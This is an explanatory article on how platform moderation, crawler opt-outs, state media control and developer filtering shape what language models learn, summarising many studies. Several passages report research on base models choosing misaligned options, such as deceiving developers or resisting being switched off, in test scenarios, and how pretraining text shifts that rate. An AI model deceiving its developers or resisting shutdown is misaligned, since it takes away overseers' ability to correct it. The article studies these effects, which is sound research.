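# How the moderation of platforms and training text shapes what AI models learn

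## What does it mean for moderation to shape what a model learns?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge collection of text, much of which developers take from the public web. Before they collect it, social media companies have deleted abusive posts, volunteers have moderated their forums, governments have ordered some topics off the web, and publishers have blocked the programs that copy pages. The developers then discard most of what remains. Some chatbots also learn from the people who talk to them, so the rules those people must follow also affect what the chatbots learn. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day in 2016, while its XiaoIce ran for years on China's heavily policed platforms.

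Moderation here means removing, blocking, reviewing or demoting content under a set of rules, whether a platform, its volunteers or a government does it. A model's environment is the text and interactions it can learn from, after others have added to and removed from them.

### How a language model is made

The developer begins with a corpus, which is simply the collected text, and cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model begins as a very large set of random numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, this amounts to lowering the sum

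$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This sum does not depend on whether the next token is polite or true. The model is trained to predict an insult in the same way as a line from an encyclopaedia, so the contents of the corpus matter a great deal.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the process in unusual detail. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then used the same prediction objective to train the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, in a stage that developers call mid-training.

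Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Given a question, a base model may well continue with four more questions, because many web pages do. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, then on preferences between answers or on scores for its attempts at a task. Most explicit alignment training, which aims at the conduct the developer wants, happens at this stage. Post-training is short compared with building the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for building its 32-billion-parameter base model and about 9 for post-training it.

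The two stages are no longer clearly separate. Both the K2 Team and Ettinger and colleagues include instructions and worked examples of assistant-like behaviour in mid-training, so a recent base model may have been trained on a good deal of text that resembles post-training data. That would make it a less accurate record of the raw web.

Most alignment research has concentrated on post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that this focus assumes pretraining leaves a "relatively neutral substrate", capable but without tendencies of its own. They doubt this assumption. They define the alignment prior as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a given character, such as an AI assistant. If the corpus sets that prior, then everyone who filtered the corpus helped shape the prior.

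### Where text drops out

Moderation starts on the platform. If a moderator deletes a post before a crawler visits, the crawler's copy will not include it. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11.8 million moderation events from Reddit alone between 2021 and 2025, across 61,261 communities.

Governments often censor through the same platforms, and a crawl doesn't show whether a post was deleted for abuse or on a censor's orders. But censors target topics and opinions rather than abuse, and a state can also publish large amounts of its own text on the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts both censorship and this kind of publishing as media control.

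The next step is crawling, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a foundation whose archive feeds many training corpora, cannot fetch every page, so it chooses where to look mainly by how central a site is in the web's network of links. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) argues that such a policy is already a form of data selection. He works for the foundation, but his results are unfavorable to it. Across 5.7 million sites, the share of a site's known pages that the crawler fetched had almost no correlation with the quality of those pages as a developer's filter would judge it.

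Sites can also refuse to be crawled. A file named robots.txt tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and the major crawlers generally obey it, although nothing forces them to. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites that a fact-checking organisation rates as unreliable. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

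The developer then filters the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and kept 38.7 billion. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-language model whose developers kept 0.08% of the 2.3 billion documents in one Common Crawl release. Hardly any of this loss came from removing offensive content. In the German case, most of it came from discarding other languages, and the profanity filter kept 99.09% of the documents that reached it. In *Olmo 3*, a filter for banned words in web addresses removed about 1%.

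Governments can also regulate this stage. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires providers of generative AI services to sample every source before they collect from it. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and they must filter whatever they do collect. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable.

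User conversations are a separate source of training data with their own screening. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six frontier developers it examined train on consumers' inputs by default but exclude business customers' inputs unless those customers opt in. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company trains on consumers' chats if they allow it. Separately, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review, including abusive ones, to train the models it uses to detect abuse and enforce its usage policy.

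### A selection model

A simple piece of arithmetic ties the stages of web collection together. Sort documents into types, and let $w(x)$ be how much text of type $x$ people write. Let $s_P(x)$, $s_C(x)$ and $s_D(x)$ be the fractions of it that survive the platform, the crawler and the developer, each counted among the documents that got through the stage before. Government censorship enters mostly through $s_P$. The chance that a document picked from the finished training set is of type $x$ is then

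$$P(x) \propto w(x)\, s_P(x)\, s_C(x)\, s_D(x).$$

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of product to estimate what gets into a corpus. They found that pages with ordinary reader comments passed the developer's filters 7.2% of the time.

For two types $a$ and $b$ the constant of proportionality cancels, and the odds multiply:

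$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{w(a)}{w(b)} \times \frac{s_P(a)}{s_P(b)} \times \frac{s_C(a)}{s_C(b)} \times \frac{s_D(a)}{s_D(b)}.$$

A filtering step changes the mix of training text only if it removes some types of text at a higher rate than others. Discarding 99% of every type leaves the mix unchanged, but a profanity filter that discards under 1% of all text can change it a lot if nearly everything it discards is abuse. The survival figures above are therefore of little use for judging composition without a breakdown by type.

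An imaginary platform has 100,000 posts, 5% of them abusive. Its moderators remove 60% of the abusive posts and, by mistake, 1% of the others. A crawler copies every remaining post, and a developer then applies a filter that removes 80% of the abusive posts in the copy and 5% of the rest.

| Stage | Abusive posts | Other posts | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5.0% |
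| After the platform | 2,000 | 94,050 | 2.1% |
| After the platform and the developer | 400 | 89,348 | 0.45% |
| After the developer alone | 1,000 | 90,250 | 1.1% |

The platform multiplies the odds that a post is abusive by $0.40/0.99 \approx 0.40$, and the developer multiplies them again by $0.20/0.95 \approx 0.21$. The last row of the table shows the result when the same developer collects from a platform with the same users but no moderators. Two developers with identical practices end up with corpora whose abusive shares differ by a factor of about 2.5, solely because one platform was moderated and the other wasn't.

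How much a platform's rules matter to a developer who filters anyway depends on how many of the same posts the moderators and the filter would remove. The calculation gives the filter the same 80% success rate on both versions of the text, but moderators and filters probably catch many of the same posts, the blatant ones. On the unmoderated text, the filter catches 4,000 of the 5,000 abusive posts and leaves 1,000. If those 4,000 include all 3,000 that the moderators removed, the filter catches only 1,000 of the 2,000 abusive posts left on the moderated text, which also leaves 1,000. The final share is then about 1.1% in both cases, and the moderation has made no difference.

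A threshold like the Chinese one instead makes the platform's moderation matter more. A forum where 8% of posts count as illegal and unhealthy is excluded entirely, but if its moderators reduce that share to 4%, the whole forum becomes eligible, including the harmless posts.

Real cases of selection by type are easiest to see at the crawler. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 40 to 50% of reputable news sites shut out CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and fewer than 5% of misinformation sites do. If CCBot obeys, the odds of misinformation against reputable news in its archive rise by a factor of somewhere between 1.6 and 2. (This counts sites, not pages, so it is only a rough guide.)

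*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift among state media, which it defines to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English web crawls, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise had two steps. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, which is a change in $w$. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers opted out of crawling. This is a change in $s_C$, and it raised the ratio of controlled to independent pages from about 3:2 to about 13:1. The shift did not require a censor or a corpus filter. Its exact size depends on how the outlets are classified (with labels from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%), and state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of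 English pages in 2025.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats $w$ as fixed, but it changes because people react to moderation. Zhou and colleagues followed Reddit users after a removal and sorted their responses into self-censorship (posting much less), compliance (continuing to post without further trouble) and resistance (breaking the rules again). Users were more likely to comply and less likely to self-censor after removals by bots than after removals by a moderators' team account. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) cites a study in which asking people to reconsider an offensive tweet reduced the number of offensive tweets they wrote later. If this effect is typical, moderation reduces offensive text by more than the number of posts it deletes.

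Other reactions to moderation may keep abuse in the training data. Earlier research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues found that bans often move harmful behaviour elsewhere, and that some users switch to coded language. A crawler may still collect abuse that has moved to another site, and coded abuse may get past a keyword filter that would have caught the plain version. Zhou and colleagues' own measures can't show which effect is larger, because users count as compliant whether they have become more civil or learned to evade the moderators.

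A growing part of the corpus also never passes through a platform. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. Moderation can affect such text only indirectly, through what those models learned or through the web pages that developers give them to start from.

The model also doesn't explain how the corpus affects behaviour. Halving the amount of some kind of text need not halve the corresponding behaviour. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, and a large enough model, trained for long enough, did better on less filtered data. That result concerns how well a model predicts text, and it may not hold for conduct. Tice and colleagues have direct evidence that conduct doesn't change in proportion to the amount of text. Their ordinary base model picked the misaligned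 option in 45% of test scenarios about AI behaviour. When they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, amounting to about 1% of the training text, the rate rose to 51%. The same amount of text about AI systems behaving well lowered it to 9%. Filtering out most text about AI affected over 9% of the pretraining data but lowered the rate only to 31%.

### Four outcomes that share a name

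Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, quote a standard definition of alignment, which is that AI systems should behave "in line with human intentions and values". They observe that this leaves open whose intentions and values. It also leaves open which behaviour is meant, and people use "alignment" for at least four kinds.

Moderation could shape four kinds of behaviour in a model. The first is civil language, meaning the absence of slurs and abuse. Researchers usually measure its opposite, toxicity, with a classifier that scores text for abusive or hateful content, though two classifiers can score the same sentence differently. The second is refusing harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The third is political slant, or whether the model favours a government, a party or a side in a dispute. The fourth is a tendency to deceive or seek power, for instance by misleading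 its developers or resisting being switched off if that served some goal. Tice and colleagues' scenarios test for this tendency.

A model can swear while refusing to help with a bomb, or lie politely. A refusal can also be a form of slant. Ball and Hackemann describe how the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square. The techniques that produce these refusals also keep other chatbots from explaining explosives.

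So evidence about one outcome does not carry over to another. In Tice and colleagues' study, for example, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems became slightly more likely to pick misaligned options after standard post-training. They suggest, but did not test separately, that this happened because the safety examples in post-training dealt with misuse and toxicity, while their scenarios dealt with deception and power-seeking.

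The selection model gives a further reason for caution. Platform moderators delete abuse, but they have no particular reason to delete a short story about a scheming robot. $s_P$ for such stories is presumably close to its value for any harmless post, so ordinary moderation should barely change their share of the corpus. Platform rules should therefore affect a model's language well before they affect its honesty towards its developers, if they affect its honesty at all.

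### Who gets the credit

The central question is how much of a model's good or bad behaviour on each of these four outcomes comes from its environment, and how much from the alignment training that followed. Tests of finished products cannot answer it. Suppose an assistant gives an abusive reply to 1% of provocative prompts. If its base model, told to act as an assistant, did so 20% of the time, post-training accounts for most of the assistant's good behaviour. If the base model's rate was only 2%, most of that behaviour was in place before post-training began, partly because of the work of forum volunteers.

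Comparing two companies' models is no easier. They usually differ in size, language and post-training as well as in the text they learned from. Each of these other differences is a confound, meaning that it could also explain any gap between the models.

A developer who overestimates how much post-training contributes will expect the same post-training method to work on any corpus. It might not work as well on text from a less moderated source, or on next year's crawl if more publishers have opted out. Ball and Hackemann add that whoever filters or manipulates public text can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing, and a developer who looks only at post-training has no way to notice.

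## What does moderation change in the text before a developer collects it?

Most of what Reddit moderators delete is not abusive. For *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) saved 1.8 million comments from 56 Reddit communities as users posted them, and later checked which ones moderators had removed. They scored the removed comments with three classifiers trained to spot offensive or hateful tweets, and by the average score 82.4% were not offensive. In a sample they labelled by hand, 71.9% of the removed comments and 80.1% of the kept comments were inoffensive.

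Many of the inoffensive comments were advertisements, or broke a rule that exists only in one community. Users can give medical advice on r/askdocs but not on r/bodyweightfitness, and r/science requires research to be less than six months old. A complaint about a games console was removed from the forum for the game Halo, perhaps because it criticised the product. Ye and colleagues also sorted 111 removed comments from a forum about stocks by the rule each had broken: 54 lacked context, 36 were uncivil and 21 were spam or self-promotion. So moderation selects for relevance and compliance with community rules as well as for civility.

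The hand-labelled figures give a rough estimate of how moderation changes the mix of text. Moderators removed about 1.84% of comments. Out of 10,000 comments, they would remove 184, about 52 of them offensive, and leave 9,816, about 1,950 of them offensive. They therefore remove 2.6% of the offensive comments and 1.7% of the rest, which lowers the offensive share from 20.0% to 19.9%. By comparison, the imaginary platform in the selection model removed 60% of its abusive posts.

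This estimate is probably too low. The hand-labelled sample had only 1,238 comments in four languages, and its definition of "offensive" includes much that moderators would tolerate. The recording may also have missed comments that an automatic filter removed immediately. Removal rates ranged from zero to 21.7% across communities. Still, if anything like this estimate holds across Reddit, deleting comments does little by itself to make the text more civil.

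### Removing posts by toxicity score

Some platforms moderate with an automatic toxicity score, which selects far more sharply. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) simulated this kind of moderation on five million political tweets from a representative sample of US users. The accounts were still active at the start of 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed most of its moderators. Google's Perspective API scored each tweet from 0 to 1, roughly the share of readers who would call it toxic. The researchers then deleted every tweet above a threshold and measured what else had changed.

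They first used BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Tweets with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each tweet is then a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the whole sample is a cloud of points. Deleting tweets can move the centre of the cloud or change its spread, and the Bhattacharyya distance combines the two. Let $\mu_1$ be the centre before deletion and $\Sigma_1$ the covariance matrix, which records how widely the points vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. With $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ for the cloud after deletion, the distance is

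$$D = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}.$$

The first term measures how far the centre has moved, relative to the cloud's spread. The second is zero if the cloud keeps its shape and size, and grows as they change. The formula assumes that both clouds follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It requires no list of topics or judgement about which tweets are worth keeping.

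Deleting tweets at random left the distance at about zero. Deleting tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 removed 3% of the tweets and distorted the cloud about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics, chosen at random. Four topics contain about 6% of the tweets, so deleting toxic tweets caused roughly twice as much distortion per tweet. The shrinking of the cloud accounted for 96% of the distance. It shrank because toxic tweets tend to be unusual in content as well as in tone.

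No topic disappeared. The threshold removed the largest shares of tweets from the topics of insults against politicians, racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter, but even there it removed roughly a tenth at most. The remaining tweets would still give a model plenty of text about racism to train on, though less of it would be angry. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. The average cosine similarity between tweets, a common alternative, hardly changed, because 97% of the tweets remained.

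Habibi and colleagues tested whether the distortion came only from losing rude words. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5 in civil language, which lowered the average toxicity of these tweets from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing toxic tweets with the civil versions distorted the cloud less than deleting them did, so deletion had removed content as well as rudeness. In a second test, they estimated which directions in the space correspond to toxicity and removed those directions from every embedding. Deleting the toxic tweets still distorted the cloud, though somewhat less than before.

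Rewriting can also lose what a post says. A tweet full of obscenities about the Mexican government became a statement of strong dislike, which kept its point. But a tweet accusing the Prophet Muhammad of several crimes was reduced to saying that he "has been described in various ways". Rewriting helped least on topics where much of the discussion was toxic and tied to a particular vocabulary.

These results describe extra filtering, because Twitter had already moderated the tweets in the sample. They also leave out how users would have reacted.

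Governments apply another standard. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that Twitter had withheld in particular countries, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort them by the likely reason. The largest group was harmful content such as racism in Germany and France, but political speech in India and Turkey, such as a tweet accusing India of using cluster bombs in Kashmir. Moderated text could therefore contain less hatred in one country and less dissent in another. A crawler in a third country might still have collected both, since each block applied only in certain places.

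### Text that people don't write

Besides deleting text, moderators change $w$, the amount of text written, because people behave differently when they know that someone is watching.

*The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) compared two chat apps that the same developers ran one after the other. The first had no moderators. In the second, a trained psychology student moderated every chat room, and everyone in the room knew it. Google's TensorFlow toxicity classifier flagged 5.2% of users' messages as toxic in the first app and 1.0% in the second.

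Wadden and colleagues did not randomly assign users to the two apps. Eight months passed between the apps and most users of the second were new, so people drawn to a supervised app may have been gentler to begin with. The second app also supplied only 317 conversations, compared with 7,079 from the first. The results were similar when the researchers compared the same months of the year and when they compared conversations of the same size. The topics were also broadly similar. These checks make season or subject an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out a difference in the users.

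The moderators' effect on civility did not depend on how much they wrote. Their presence seems to have been enough, which suggests deterrence. If moderation explains the whole difference, it cut the odds that a message was toxic by about 82%. By the estimate above, deletion on Reddit cut the odds of offensive text by only about 1%. A private counselling app is very different from a public forum, and the studies used different classifiers and definitions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that counting deletions misses most of moderation's effect on a platform's language.

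Moderation can also discourage harmless text. If the Reddit users in Zhou and colleagues' study who posted less after a removal had mostly written ordinary comments, the corpus loses those too. In the mental health chats, by contrast, users wrote about twice as many messages per conversation when a moderator was present, and they spoke more openly about anxiety and sadness. Habibi and colleagues cite research in which toxic language drove people, especially minorities, out of discussions, so a lack of moderation also silences people. Which effect is larger probably varies between communities.

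Bans also push some abuse to other sites, as Zhou and colleagues noted. What this does to a training corpus depends on where the crawler goes. Suppose a ban causes a fraction $m$ of a community's abuse to reappear elsewhere, and the crawler copies a fraction $c_{\text{old}}$ of the old site and $c_{\text{new}}$ of the new one. The ban reduces the abuse in the corpus if

$$m\,c_{\text{new}} < c_{\text{old}}.$$

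When a ban pushes abusive users to another site, it should more often than not reduce the abuse that reaches a corpus, because Common Crawl favours well-linked sites and a newly founded forum usually isn't one. But if half the abuse moves to a site that the crawler copies twice as thoroughly, and the other half stops, the crawler collects as much abuse as before. Migration also gathers abuse in one place, where a developer can exclude it by blocking a single address.

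### Copies made before a removal

Once a moderator removes a Reddit comment, its original text is no longer available, so Ye and colleagues had to save comments before they were removed. Yadav and colleagues worked from a list of tweets that an archive had sampled from Twitter's live stream. When they asked Twitter for the text, in some cases years later, they could not recover tweets that users had since deleted.

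A web crawler can accidentally preserve text that moderators later remove, if it visits between the posting and the removal. For a single crawl, this interval is probably short. A crawler that reaches a discussion a year after it ended will find only what the moderators left, so the removed posts it preserves are mostly those that were recent when it visited. Developers who combine many years of crawls have more chances to capture each post before its removal. Review before publication, as on the Chinese encyclopaedia Baidu Baike, prevents crawlers from capturing rejected text because it is never posted.

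Old copies of pages also remain available to developers after a site blocks crawlers, so blocking mainly affects new text. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those same pages.

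### Which sites refuse crawlers

Refusing a crawler filters the corpus in the same way moderation does, and researchers can measure it much better. It isn't moderation, though, because it doesn't involve judging whether the content breaks a rule.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) documented the early stage of websites using robots.txt files to restrict crawlers. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), that study found restrictive files on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training corpora, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains. Blocking was already more common among news sites. *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?* (Fletcher, 2024) found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

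Recent figures for the share of sites that block AI crawlers run from under 1% to nearly 80%, mostly because researchers count different sites. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in January that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler. IPTC's page *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers a wider group of about 500 publishers. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found that 41.3% of them block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, more than block any other crawler, and about half block no AI crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites of every kind blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand.

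Ordinary websites rarely refuse AI crawlers by name. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, and between 0.7% and 3.8% had opted out of AI training. The count leaves out sites that refuse all bots without mentioning AI, which can be numerous. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web scraping, found that 12.7% of 11,100 pages named AI crawlers in their rules and a further 27.2% refused all bots.

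Many website owners who have opted out of AI training may not know it. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from one company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops and sets "no AI training" as the default. The opt-out appeared on its shops between August and September 2026. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. On services where owners have to opt out themselves, at most 2.1% of sites had done so. A single company's default can therefore withdraw thousands of sites from training in a month, if developers honour the opt-outs.

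News sites that refuse crawlers clearly differ in content from those that allow them, and this difference is what matters most for a model's behaviour. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets with a high rating for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 8.4% with a mixed rating and 3.7% with a low one. This agrees with Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' comparison of reputable and misinformation sites, although both studies took their ratings from the same organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. Blocking also varied by political leaning, with 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocking GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

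The difference is recent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted 15,200 sites by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, 2.6% of sites with a balanced audience and 3.0% of sites with a one-sided audience blocked CCBot. By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the one-sided ones, and the results for CCBot were similar. Popularity doesn't fully account for such gaps. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable and misinformation sites blocked crawlers at similar rates among the roughly 10,000 most popular sites, but the rates differed more among less popular sites.

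Some sites also block crawlers at the server. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and were refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. In robots.txt, 42% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites disallowed the same crawler. How much the server blocks narrow this gap depends on how many are on sites that already refuse in robots.txt. If sites block at the server regardless of their robots.txt rules, the blocks remove a quarter of each group, and the ratio of misinformation to reputable news still rises by a factor of about 1.7. If every reputable site that blocks at the server also has a robots.txt rule, the factor drops to about 1.2. The evidence favours the higher figure, because 47% of the reputable sites that refused both Anthropic crawler names tested had matching robots.txt rules, not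 much more than the 42% among all reputable sites.

Finished corpora have changed in the expected direction. In FineWeb, a cleaned English selection from Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share from strongly partisan sites grew, with estimates of the relative increase ranging from 12% to 55%. They don't attribute either change to blocking. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, so not every kind of quality declined.

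Blocking also affects developers unequally. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde have licensing agreements with OpenAI and allow its crawlers but block others. Two companies that crawl the web in the same month can therefore collect different news.

### What researchers have to infer

Sites' refusals to be crawled are easy to undercount, even though anyone can read them in the sites' robots.txt files and Common Crawl keeps old copies of those files. Lawenda compared Common Crawl's list of Slovak sites with a random sample from the country's domain registry and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, seldom get onto it. The comparison was possible only because the Slovak registry publishes every domain name.

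No public corpus records the posts that platforms deleted before the crawl, so $s_P$ must be estimated from indirect evidence. Recordings like Ye and colleagues' capture some deletions, but only on one platform for three weeks. Simulations like Habibi and colleagues' start with text that has already been moderated. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because researchers can only estimate what people would have written without moderators by comparing them with people elsewhere, who may differ in other ways.

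## What happens when developers filter the training text themselves?

Developers still have the text they filter out, so they can train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, keep everything else the same, and compare the two. This experiment is impossible for text that platforms have deleted. The results so far depend on what the developer removes. Filtering out technical knowledge leaves a model without that knowledge, and this is hard to reverse. Filtering out abusive and harmful text is less reliable, and in two studies the model trained on cleaner text behaved worse after post-training.

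### How the filters work and what they wrongly remove

Recall and precision describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter catches, which in the selection model is $1 - s_D$ for that type of text. Precision is the share of caught text that is unwanted. Precision tends to be low when unwanted text is rare, because a filter that discards even a few percent of harmless documents may then remove more harmless documents than unwanted ones.

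The simplest filter is a word blocklist. The best-known early example is C4, a cleaned selection from Common Crawl that Raffel and colleagues described in 2020. Its developers removed every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". This method removes pages about abuse as well as abusive pages if they contain a listed word. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Dodge and colleagues that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so filters discard good text too.

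A more specialised blocklist has the same problem. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a model from learning biology related to weapons, and used harmless expert knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers and discarded every document containing at least two of them. On labelled test documents, the list had a recall of 98% but a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not ones it was meant to remove.

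The blocklist's precision was probably much lower on ordinary web text. It discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues then ran the same documents through a trained classifier and discarded only those it rated more likely than not to be on target, which reduced the share to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist discarded were harmless.

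Developers who filter with a classifier choose a threshold score and remove documents that score above it. A lower threshold catches more of the targeted material but also removes more unrelated text. In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so they discarded any document with a passage that the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being targeted material. A random sample of the discarded documents included a page about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

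Classifiers that look for any kind of harm make stranger mistakes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several language models by having them rate how harmful web pages were, from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Maini and colleagues chose two other models and used the higher score for each page, which caught more harmful text but also flagged more harmless pages.

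Quality filters, which account for much more of the discarded text, score how closely a document resembles text that the developer considers good, such as educational writing. Their mistakes are harder to define. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests that some of the discarded pages would have been useful, but nobody has identified which ones. Quality filters also change what a model learns. Rathi and Radford had to train on the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb. The filters may also change a model's tone, since neither insults nor small talk resembles a textbook.

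The newest method filters single tokens. A classifier marks the set $F$ of unwanted tokens in a document, and the developer leaves them out of the sum that pretraining minimises:

$$-\sum_{t \notin F} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model still reads the marked tokens as context but never learns to predict them. In a stricter version, the developer also replaces them with a blank. Either way, a long document with one unwanted sentence loses only that sentence. Token filtering makes mistakes too, mostly on text closely related to the unwanted subject. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, their models also became slightly worse at biology, but other sciences and the humanities were unaffected.

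### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Most developers filter out toxic text because they assume that a model trained on less of it will produce less of it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) found that toxicity filtering did make models less toxic, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this trade-off still holds after post-training. Earlier research had found that alignment training leaves the mechanisms that produce toxic text in place and only teaches the model to bypass them. They reasoned that if these mechanisms remain, a model that represents toxicity clearly might be easier to control.

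Their argument depends on how a model stores concepts. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept $i$ with direction $v_i$ of length one, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

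$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps with a harmless concept at 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless concept. Correcting an entangled concept therefore damages the model's other abilities.

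Li and colleagues first tested whether rare concepts are more entangled in a toy model with only four dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own pattern. This gave the model 12 features to fit into 4 dimensions. With $N$ features and $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}},$$

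which is 0.43 here. In practice the average was about 0.8. When one source supplied much less text than the others, its features were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers increased its share, over ten training runs for each mixture, its entanglement fell towards the average.

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of clean text, from C4, plus enough posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. The researchers trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, a loss of good training data can't explain any harm.

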